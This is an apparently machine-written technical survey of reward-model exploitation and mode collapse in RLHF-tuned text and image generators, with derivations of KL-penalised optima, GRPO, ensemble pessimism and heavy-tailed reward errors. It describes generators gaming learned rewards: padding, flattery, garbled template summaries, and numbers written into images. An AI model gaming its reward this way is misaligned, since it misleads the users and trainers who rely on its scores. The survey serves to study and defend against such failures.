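# Uncertainty estimates and diversity objectives as defences against reward-model exploitation in generative models

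## How generators are tuned on learned rewards, and how they exploit them

Text and image generators first learn by imitation. A language model learns to predict the next word of human writing, and an image generator learns to turn random noise into pictures that fit their captions. This training does not directly optimise for what users want, which is a helpful answer or a picture that matches the request and looks good. Developers therefore collect human judgements of the generator's outputs, train a second network, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the generator so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for is the true reward.

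Past some point, further training often raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. This is reward-model exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimisation. The same training can also cause mode collapse, in which a generator's outputs concentrate on a few kinds, whether or not those kinds are good. The two failures often occur together, and many papers treat them as one.

### From pairs of outputs to a score

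Most reward models learn from comparisons. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer themselves, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out. In the experiments of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labellers read a post from the website Reddit and picked the better of two summaries. The reward model was a language model with one extra layer that turned its reading of post and summary into a single number, $r$. Training fitted that number to the labellers' choices by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

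$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. The formula predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Reducing this loss over many thousands of pairs widens the score gap between outputs when labellers agree on which is better and narrows it when they are split. Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same prediction, so only differences matter and the scale has no natural zero. In the summarisation work, the researchers set the zero by hand at the average score of the human-written summaries.

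### Using the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator draws n outputs for a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means a harder search for high scores, and it moves the chosen outputs further from the generator's usual ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives this distance as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The distance grows slowly, reaching about 8.4 at 12,500 draws per prompt, the most the study's resources allowed.

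Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, which in this setting bears the name policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Nearly every method of this kind also compares the policy with a reference model, usually a copy of the generator from before this training, and charges the policy for moving away from it. For a prompt $x$ and output $y$, the reward becomes

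$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the output. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, hence the name KL penalty. The weight β sets its strength. If the policy has come to produce some answer eight times as often as the reference model did, then with β at 0.1 that answer loses 0.21 of its reward. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a simple closed form, which matters for mode collapse.

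*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single mode, and it keeps outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. The use of one penalty against both problems may partly explain why the literature so often conflates them.

For the updates themselves, the standard algorithm was long Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO multiplies each change in probability by an advantage, which measures how far an output's reward lies above or below that of comparable outputs, and it clips the changes so that no single update moves the policy far. To know what counts as a comparable reward, PPO trains another network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. The policy answers the same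 question $G$ times, and the group supplies its own standard of comparison:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a β of 0.04. It added the KL penalty directly to the training loss to avoid complicating the advantages.

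Because of the division, rewards of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04 give exactly the same four advantages as before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this bias for questions with right and wrong answers. When the policy gets nearly all or nearly none right, the standard deviation is small, so the advantages are large. The consequence is worse with a learned reward, because a spread of a few hundredths may be only error in the scores, and the division produces advantages as large as those from a much wider spread.

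A diffusion image generator fits the same scheme. It starts from noise and cleans the picture in a series of steps. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each step as a decision and gave a reward only at the last step, when the finished image is scored. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought GRPO to flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models but normally have deterministic steps. They added randomness to the steps so that one prompt yields a group of different images. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) criticises the use of the final image's advantage for every step, even a bad step that later ones repaired. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the Flow-GRPO code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the prompt's own group, which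 should magnify tiny differences in reward less.

### Why an accurate score fails under optimisation

A reward model can predict human choices well on its own data and still make a poor target, partly because selection favours answers that the model overrates. If a thousand answers are equally good and the model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 3.2 above the true reward on average. Best-of-1000 keeps the answer with that score, which raises the proxy reward by 3.2 but leaves the true reward unchanged. The average error over a dataset is therefore weak evidence of how good a target the model is. Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that the error at the output that maximises the score is what matters.

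Tuning also changes which outputs the reward model must score. Its training pairs came from an earlier generator. As the policy moves away from that generator, it produces outputs that were rare or absent in those pairs, so no human choices constrained their scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes optimisation as pushing the policy into these thinly covered regions, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. *HPSv3++* (2026) gives the same account for image generators, whose images drift away from the reward model's training data while the reward model stays frozen.

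The summarisation experiments show how much a metric's accuracy depends on the outputs it scores. ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only by imitation. On summaries from the model tuned with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. That model had not been tuned on ROUGE, so the change in the summaries was enough to lower the agreement.

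Generators can also exploit small biases in a reward model. When labellers edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, they preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time, which suggests a bias towards longer summaries. This bias only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary pairs, but a generator optimised against the reward model can keep raising its score by writing longer summaries.

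To study how exploitation develops, the same researchers trained a range of policies against an early reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted improvement, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Black and colleagues also found exploitation in image generation. They used a vision-language model to describe each picture and gave more reward the closer the description was to the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

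Black and colleagues doubted that the KL penalty would prevent this exploitation. They cited evidence from language models that the penalty may achieve no more than stopping training early, and they picked by hand the last version of each model before it deteriorated. The Flow-GRPO experiments suggest that the penalty can do more. Liu and colleagues rewarded images for showing the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. Early stopping could hardly have produced this combination, since the penalised policy gave up none of the reward. However, the penalised runs took longer, and some prompts still showed exploitation. The reward also came from fixed rules applied to an object detector's findings, so the result may not carry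 over to a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Exploitation and mode collapse are different failures

Liu and colleagues count a loss of either quality or diversity as reward hacking. Their own results show why it is better to treat the two separately. Varied outputs are sometimes good and sometimes bad, and so are narrow ones.

| | Good outputs | Bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Varied** | Images tuned on a preference score with a KL penalty (Liu and colleagues) | Padded or flattering answers that differ with the question and the user (Wang and colleagues) |
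| **Narrow** | Images tuned on the same score without the penalty: attractive, all in one style (Liu and colleagues) | Summaries that force every post into one garbled template (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) |

The two image cases come from one experiment, in which the reward was PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. Without the KL penalty, the image-quality score was 4.16, compared with 4.07 before tuning, but different random starting points gave nearly identical pictures. With the penalty, measured quality was as good, the pictures stayed varied, and the PickScore was only slightly lower, at 23.31 compared with 23.41. The researchers suspect that their quality measures overlap with PickScore, in which case the measures could share its mistakes.

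The garbled summaries show both failures. Whatever the post was about, from a broken fridge to a secretive girlfriend, the over-optimised policy's summary described something "negatively effecting" the writer's life and ended with some variant of "pls halp".

Padding and flattery are harder to notice. Wang and colleagues describe policies that pad their answers with repetition and empty phrases, and others that agree with whatever the user believes. A flattering model gives opposite answers to users with opposite opinions, so a measure of variety might not detect the flattery.

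A remedy for one failure therefore need not fix the other. Rewarding variety does not correct answers that are already varied and wrong. If a policy repeats one excellent picture, discounting uncertain scores won't help, since that picture's score is correct. Mode collapse can occur even when the reward model is accurate, because if one output is the best, a policy that produces nothing else earns the highest average reward.

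### Two kinds of uncertainty

Any method that acts on the unreliability of a score should distinguish uncertainty in the reward model from disagreement among raters. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among annotators at 60 to 75%. More data will not remove this disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, a perfectly trained reward model will score A 0.41 higher than B, and that estimate can be quite certain even though the raters still disagree.

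Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the score itself. It comes from a lack of relevant training data, so collecting more reduces it. In the simplest Bradley-Terry setting, four times as many comparisons halve the standard error of a score. Epistemic uncertainty can be high even when raters all agree. For example, every rater would reject a page of gibberish, but a reward model with nothing like it in its training data may give it almost any score.

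When a reward model predicts a probability near 0.5, people may be evenly split on the pair, or the model may have no basis for a prediction. The probability alone doesn't distinguish these cases. This matters for a defence against exploitation because a penalty on rater disagreement would steer the policy away from matters of taste without discouraging gibberish that exploits the reward model. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can also miss errors that raters share. If raters consistently favour long answers for being long, training on more of their judgements will reinforce that bias while lowering the estimated uncertainty.

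### The two defences and the evidence for them

Uncertainty-based defences estimate how uncertain each score is, for instance from the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, and weaken the reward or the update where uncertainty is high. Diversity objectives change the reward or the training target to favour policies that keep their outputs varied.

The evidence on these defences comes in four kinds. Mathematical analysis can show exactly what an ideal policy would do under a given objective, provided that its assumptions hold. Tests with a simulated true reward replace human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which labels the training pairs for much smaller proxy models. Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. This makes the true reward available for every output, but the gold model is itself a neural network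 and may be easier for other networks to imitate than people are. Tests on human preference data avoid that problem but have far fewer judgements to work with. Tests on image generators often have to replace human judges with a held-out reward model, which is one not used in the training or the uncertainty estimates.

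## Mathematical analysis of why reward maximisation narrows outputs

Mode collapse can happen even when the reward model has no errors. Suppose a generator can produce three pictures for a prompt, and a perfectly accurate reward model scores them 1.00, 0.99 and 0.20. A policy that alternates between the two good pictures gets an average reward of 0.995. A policy that always produces the first gets 1.00, the highest possible average, because any probability on another picture lowers it. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse" and regard it as a flaw in the standard reinforcement-learning objective for language models.

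Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove in general that maximising average reward puts all probability on the highest-scoring outputs. They use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, so each output $y$ contributes $p(y)\,(r(y) - \lambda)$ to the quantity being maximised. If any output scored above $\lambda$, raising its probability without limit would raise the total without limit, so $\lambda$ must be at least the highest reward. If $\lambda$ were higher, every output would get probability zero, which violates the constraint. So $\lambda$ equals the highest reward, and every output that scores less gets probability zero. When several outputs tie for the highest reward, any division of probability among them is optimal, including giving everything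 to one.

The proof holds for every reward function and every tuning algorithm, but it assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, which real networks can't. However, Jena and colleagues saw severe loss of variety even when they trained only a small set of added weights.

Their argument also explains why an earlier remedy failed. DRaFT tunes an image generator by passing the reward's gradient back through it, and its developers had tried switching off random parts of the reward network each time it scored an image. Variety still collapsed, even with more than 95% of the reward network switched off. Averaged over the random choices, such a network is another reward function with its own top-scoring output. The same reasoning applies to the average score of an ensemble and to pessimism, which subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each score. Either may change which output scores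 highest, but plain maximisation still favours a single output.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the problem, because the charge on an output grows as the policy makes it more probable. For a given prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

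$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = -\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Tuning with a KL penalty therefore amounts to matching a target distribution that the reward, the reference model and β determine in advance.

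Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence, and argue that this explains how the penalty avoids collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and makes a stronger-sounding claim, that the policy cannot collapse onto one output or a few because every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability under $\pi^*$.

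That conclusion is true only if "some probability" may be absurdly small. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set a more useful standard: a varied optimum should give all high-reward outputs high probability. To check it, they compare two outputs at a time, which makes $Z$ cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

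If the reference model is equally likely to produce either output, their odds under the optimal policy depend only on the reward gap divided by β. With a gap of 0.1 and β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the odds in favour of the better output are $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ to 1. The policy will almost never produce the inferior output, though its probability stays above zero. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that labellers would prefer the better output only 52.5% of the time. With β at 1, the policy's odds would equal the labellers' odds.

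GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can sharpen the contrast further. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a reward gap of 0.01 becomes a gap of 1. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the odds in favour of the higher-reward output are then $e^{25}$, about 70 billion to 1, as long as the standard deviation stays the same.

**Equal rewards.** When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential term is 1 and their relative odds are the same as under the reference model. If the reference model made one correct answer 15 times as likely as another, the optimal policy does too, at every value of β. This case is common in mathematics and programming, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers less likely, but a correct answer that the reference model rarely gave stays just as rare relative to the other correct answers.

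**Unequal rewards and unequal reference probabilities.** Here β decides which output wins. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, mode A has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while mode B has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The reference model favours A by 6.7 to 1. The two modes are equally likely when β is 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. The odds formula gives the following:

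| β | Odds at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | A favoured, 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | A favoured, 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | Even |
| 0.10 | B favoured, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.01 | B favoured, about 10 billion to 1 |

A large β would preserve both modes, but it would also leave much of the probability on outputs with low rewards. With many modes, usually no single β balances them all, so GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards instead, in a method called mode-anchored rewards.

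Other penalties reduce the problem without removing it. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability. If it replaces the KL penalty, with weight η, the optimum is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\eta}$. Outputs with equal rewards then become equally likely, but small reward gaps still produce very large odds. Another option is the forward KL, which swaps the two models in the usual penalty (the reverse KL) so that it averages over the reference model's outputs. It has a reputation for preserving variety. The optimum becomes $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a reference model splits evenly between two outputs, with the same gap of 0.1 and β of 0.001. The odds are then about 200 to 1, far lower than $e^{100}$, but the better output still takes 99.5% of the probability.

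The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), states a broader conclusion than the October 2025 preprint, adding in its abstract that the objective causes collapse whatever algorithm optimises it. Both abstracts list equal rewards among the settings that concentrate the optimum. As the preprint's introduction explains, this happens only if the reference model already gives the correct answers very different probabilities. If the reference model gives them equal probabilities, the optimum does too. "Designed to mode collapse" is therefore a fair description of a weak KL penalty combined with varied rewards, but too strong for KL penalties in general.

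### Collapse on the way to the optimum

The odds formula describes the result of perfect training, but actual runs can lose more variety than that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. At the optimum, the model would have kept its original odds between them. Across a range of KL weights, all but one run ended with a single answer. It was usually 1, which the original model favoured, but some runs ended on 2, a reversal of the original odds that the optimum cannot explain.

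Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the course of training. In their simplified model, the policy chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, and each outcome has an adjustable number, its logit, that determines its probability. Training without a penalty moves the logits in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The update to outcome $i$ is then $p_i a_i$, its probability times its advantage, because the policy learns only from outcomes that it samples. The odds between two outcomes change at the rate

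$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has 0.2. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Each answer's update is its probability times its advantage, which gives 0.10 and 0.06 for the correct answers. The more common one therefore gains probability relative to the other, although their rewards are equal, and its larger share keeps its updates larger. Solving the equations for this example shows that the odds between the correct answers rise from 1.7 to 1 at the start to 3.7 to 1 when the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, and to 9.5 to 1 when it has fallen to 0.1%. A common answer can even temporarily gain probability relative to a rarer one with a higher reward.

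In another demonstration by Sinha and colleagues, a policy trained with GRPO moved across a grid towards two end points with equal rewards. One could be reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both early in training, but nearly all of its attempts eventually went to the end point with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. Since the policy had already found the other end point, a failure to explore can't explain this.

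The theorem is narrower than some of the claims based on it. The abstract describes the log-odds as changing linearly with the difference in reward, but the equation multiplies each advantage by a probability, so the change is not linear. If only the two correct answers existed, both advantages would be zero and the odds would not change. In the three-answer example the odds do grow without limit, but much more slowly than the exponential divergence that Sinha and colleagues describe. A KL penalty also changes the equation, because it pulls the odds between equally rewarded answers back towards those of the reference model. The theorem still gives a convincing reason for collapse to go further than the optimum requires when the penalty is weak. Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides an outcome's reward by its current frequency.

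Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead attribute lost diversity to the divergence that training minimises between the policy and its target. $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ penalises the policy heavily for producing outputs that are improbable under the target, but only lightly for omitting some of the outputs that the target includes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the field's focus on this divergence has left alternatives largely unexamined.

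GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the leniency matters mainly for policies too inflexible to match the target. A single bell curve fitted to two peaks can only fit one or straddle both, whereas a flexible distribution can fit both peaks under either divergence. This assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops earlier, so the choice of divergence may well matter in practice, though no divergence can lead a policy to variety that its target lacks.

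### When the KL penalty fails against reward errors

The KL penalty is also meant to limit exploitation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely at this if the error in the reward, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward, is heavy-tailed. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Extreme values are then still rare, but far more likely than under a normal distribution.

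The proof constructs a policy that exploits such errors at almost no cost:

1. Choose a high threshold $t$. Let $q$ be the small probability that the reference model's output has a proxy reward above it.
2. Raise the total probability of those outputs from $q$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is the desired gain in reward. Scale all other outputs down slightly to make room.
3. A share $c/t$ of outputs now scores above $t$, so the average proxy reward rises by about $c$ or more.
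4. The KL divergence of the new policy is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/q)$.
5. Under a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$. Raising the threshold therefore drives the divergence to zero while the gain stays at $c$ or more.

Suppose $q$ is $t^{-3}$, $c$ is 10 and the threshold is 10,000. The policy then gains at least 10 in average proxy reward with a KL divergence of about 0.02. Raising the threshold to a million lowers the divergence to about 0.0003. If $q$ were the light tail $e^{-t}$, the divergence would stay close to 10 however high the threshold. In the heavy-tailed case, the sum $Z$ is infinite, so the formula for $\pi^*$ does not define an optimum.

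At the threshold of 10,000, the altered policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model 999 times in 1,000. If the true reward has a light tail, the policy's average true reward hardly improves. Its outputs remain varied, so this is exploitation without mode collapse, and neither the KL divergence nor a measure of variety would reveal it.

To see whether real reward models have such errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open language reward models, using up to 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the result for one of the models on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. The construction is impossible if the reward is bounded.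 Even with heavy tails, other policies also score highly, so training may not find the exploiting ones. Although the theorem removes a guarantee against exploitation, it doesn't explain the exploitation that experiments have already found.

Dependence between error and quality is a more likely explanation. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors have light tails and are independent of a true reward that has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true reward at the optimum rise without limit. Their counterexample shows why independence is essential. In it, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a score with a random error of variance 4, and all others get an exact score. The average error is zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As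 selection grows stricter, the average true reward of the selected outputs falls back to zero. Real reward models that overrate padding have errors that depend on the output in a similar way.

### Is the reward or the objective at fault?

Jena and colleagues define reward hacking as the model producing only a very small subset of samples, which is mode collapse. They conclude from their proof that reward hacking is inevitable without regularisation and is not due to deficiencies in existing rewards. For mode collapse, the proof holds even if the reward is correct.

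If the reward is correct, no policy can score higher than the collapsed one, and collapse is desirable when a question has a single correct answer. The proof of collapse assumes nothing about how the proxy reward differs from the true reward, so it cannot show that the surviving output is bad. That depends entirely on the reward model's error on the outputs it scores highest.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues, who developed DRaFT, took the opposite view in 2023. Jena and colleagues quote their argument that "Reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards", and that finding these gaps quickly is a crucial step in fixing the reward. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wu and colleagues similarly blame the narrow styles and overexposure of tuned image generators on over-optimisation along the reward model's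 own biases.

Some of Jena and colleagues' results support the DRaFT developers. Images from the generator tuned without regularisation matched their prompts less well than the original generator's, according to CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text. They also looked more like cartoons, even when the prompt asked for a photo. Neither result follows from the proof. A correct reward would have penalised a cartoon when a photo was requested, so these are faults of the reward.

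Both sides are partly right, because bad outputs under optimisation point to a faulty reward, while lost variety can follow from the objective alone. A faulty reward can still determine which narrow style the model produces, as Fang and colleagues suggest, and correcting it may then replace one narrow style with a better one. In a sense, the reward is also at fault for lost variety, because a reward model scores one output at a time and cannot reflect a user's wish for four pictures to differ from one another. More accurate scores for single pictures would not change this.

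The remedy depends on which diagnosis is correct. If the objective is at fault, a diversity objective is needed even with a perfect reward model, and the added variety will lower average reward somewhat. For image generators, the change can be made after training. Jena and colleagues propose annealed importance guidance, in which the original generator guides the early steps of each picture. If the reward is at fault, a diversity objective may make the reward model's errors harder to notice. It is better to collect human judgements of the outputs the policy settled on and retrain the reward model on those judgements.

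Applying a diversity objective to a faulty reward can help or hurt. For example, a diversity objective might produce each of the ten outputs above some score with equal probability, whereas plain maximisation always produces the top scorer. If the top scorer is an overrated failure and the other nine are good, the diversity objective reduces the failure rate from 100% to 10%. But it raises the failure rate from zero to 90% if the top scorer is good and the other nine are overrated failures.

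## Mathematical analysis of acting on uncertain rewards

A diversity objective helps when the top-scoring output is overrated. A single reward model gives no sign of this, but disagreement among several can. Developers can train an ensemble on the same comparisons, starting each member from different random weights, and look for outputs on which the scores diverge. A policy can then avoid the disputed outputs, which is called pessimism, or produce a mixture of the outputs that different reward models score highly. These nearly opposite responses both have a mathematical justification, but they rest on different assumptions about what the disagreement means.

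### Combining the scores of an ensemble

Coste and colleagues define three rules for turning the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of an ensemble into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \mu - \lambda \sigma^2 \;\text{ with }\; \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \mu)^2$$

The weight λ sets how much reward an output loses per unit of variance. With three reward models and λ at 0.5, the rules treat a good answer and two exploits as follows:

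| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 12, 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The single inflated score in the 12, 3, 3 exploit raises its mean above the good answer's. Taking the minimum discards that score and puts the good answer ahead of the exploit. The variance penalty does too, since the exploit's variance is (36 + 9 + 9)/3 = 18, which lowers its score by 9 points. Any λ above 1/18 would do the same. But every rule ranks the 8, 8, 8 exploit first. When all members give the same score, the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean all equal that score, so no choice of λ helps.

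A guarantee against exploitation must limit how far scores fall below the true reward, as well as how far they rise above it. Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward. That condition ensures only that the minimum never exceeds the true reward. Suppose one answer has a true reward of 6 and a minimum score of 2, and another has a true reward of 4 and a minimum score of 3. Training on the minimum moves the policy to the second answer, so the proxy reward rises from 2 to 3 while the true reward falls from 6 to 4.

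The variance penalty can rank an output below one that every member scores lower. For example, every member scores an output with scores of 12, 6 and 6 above the good answer, but its mean of 8 and variance of 8 give it a reward of 4. It loses only because the members disagree about how much better it is. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling them all doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ must be halved to keep the ranking.

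Reward models have no common zero point, so two members of an ensemble could agree on every comparison and still differ by a constant, which would look like uncertainty. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) avoids this by measuring uncertainty relative to a reference point. But in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten scoring heads on the same comparisons and found variances of 3 to 14 in their scores for the same answer. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially across the heads, which constant offsets can't explain.

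### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward of an output as unknown, with each member's score equally likely to be right. An imagined opponent then shifts weight towards the members with low scores, and pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. After the opponent's best move, the output is worth

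$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k} \sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

If β is very large, the penalty for shifting weight keeps the opponent from moving much, and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

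For other distributions the variance penalty is only an approximation, and it is poor when the scores are widely spread compared with β. For the 12, 3, 3 exploit with β at 10, the exact formula gives 5.20 and the variance penalty gives 5.10. With β at 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the exact value is 3.41, but the variance penalty gives −3, even though no reweighting of 12, 3 and 3 can produce a negative number. Hahami and colleagues point out this danger but still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate than the variance, which has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

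They also suggest giving the opponent the same β as the KL penalty, so that λ does not need tuning. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, λ would be 12.5 and the exploit's reward would be −219. Such a large penalty would drive the policy away from outputs on which the reward models disagree only slightly. Hahami and colleagues note that the two weights can differ, and setting them separately seems better when β is this small.

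Pessimism doesn't follow from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In Korbak and Perez's Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, the evidence for an output is $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging that evidence over an uncertain reward gives an effective reward of $\beta \log \text{mean}(e^{r_i/\beta})$, which is never below the mean reward. With β at 1, the exploit with scores of 12, 3 and 3 would have an effective reward of 10.9, compared with a mean of 6. Uncertainty raises the reward because the exponential gives most weight to the highest score. The case for pessimism has to rest instead on the fact that optimisation selects for errors in the reward.

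### What pessimism guarantees

The main argument for penalising uncertainty comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of records without letting it try new actions. Algorithms that can explore often add a bonus for uncertainty so that the policy tries unfamiliar options and learns about them. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) turns that bonus into a penalty. Tuning against a frozen reward model is a similar problem because the policy's new outputs bring in no new human judgements.

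Let $\hat r(y)$ be the estimated reward of an output, $r(y)$ its true reward, and $u(y)$ a bound on the error, so that $|\hat r(y) - r(y)| \le u(y)$ for every output. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average of $\hat r - u$. Then for any rival policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]$$

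1. The true reward of an output is at least $\hat r - u$, because the estimate is at most $u$ too high.
2. No rival has a higher average of $\hat r - u$ than $\hat\pi$, by the choice of $\hat\pi$.
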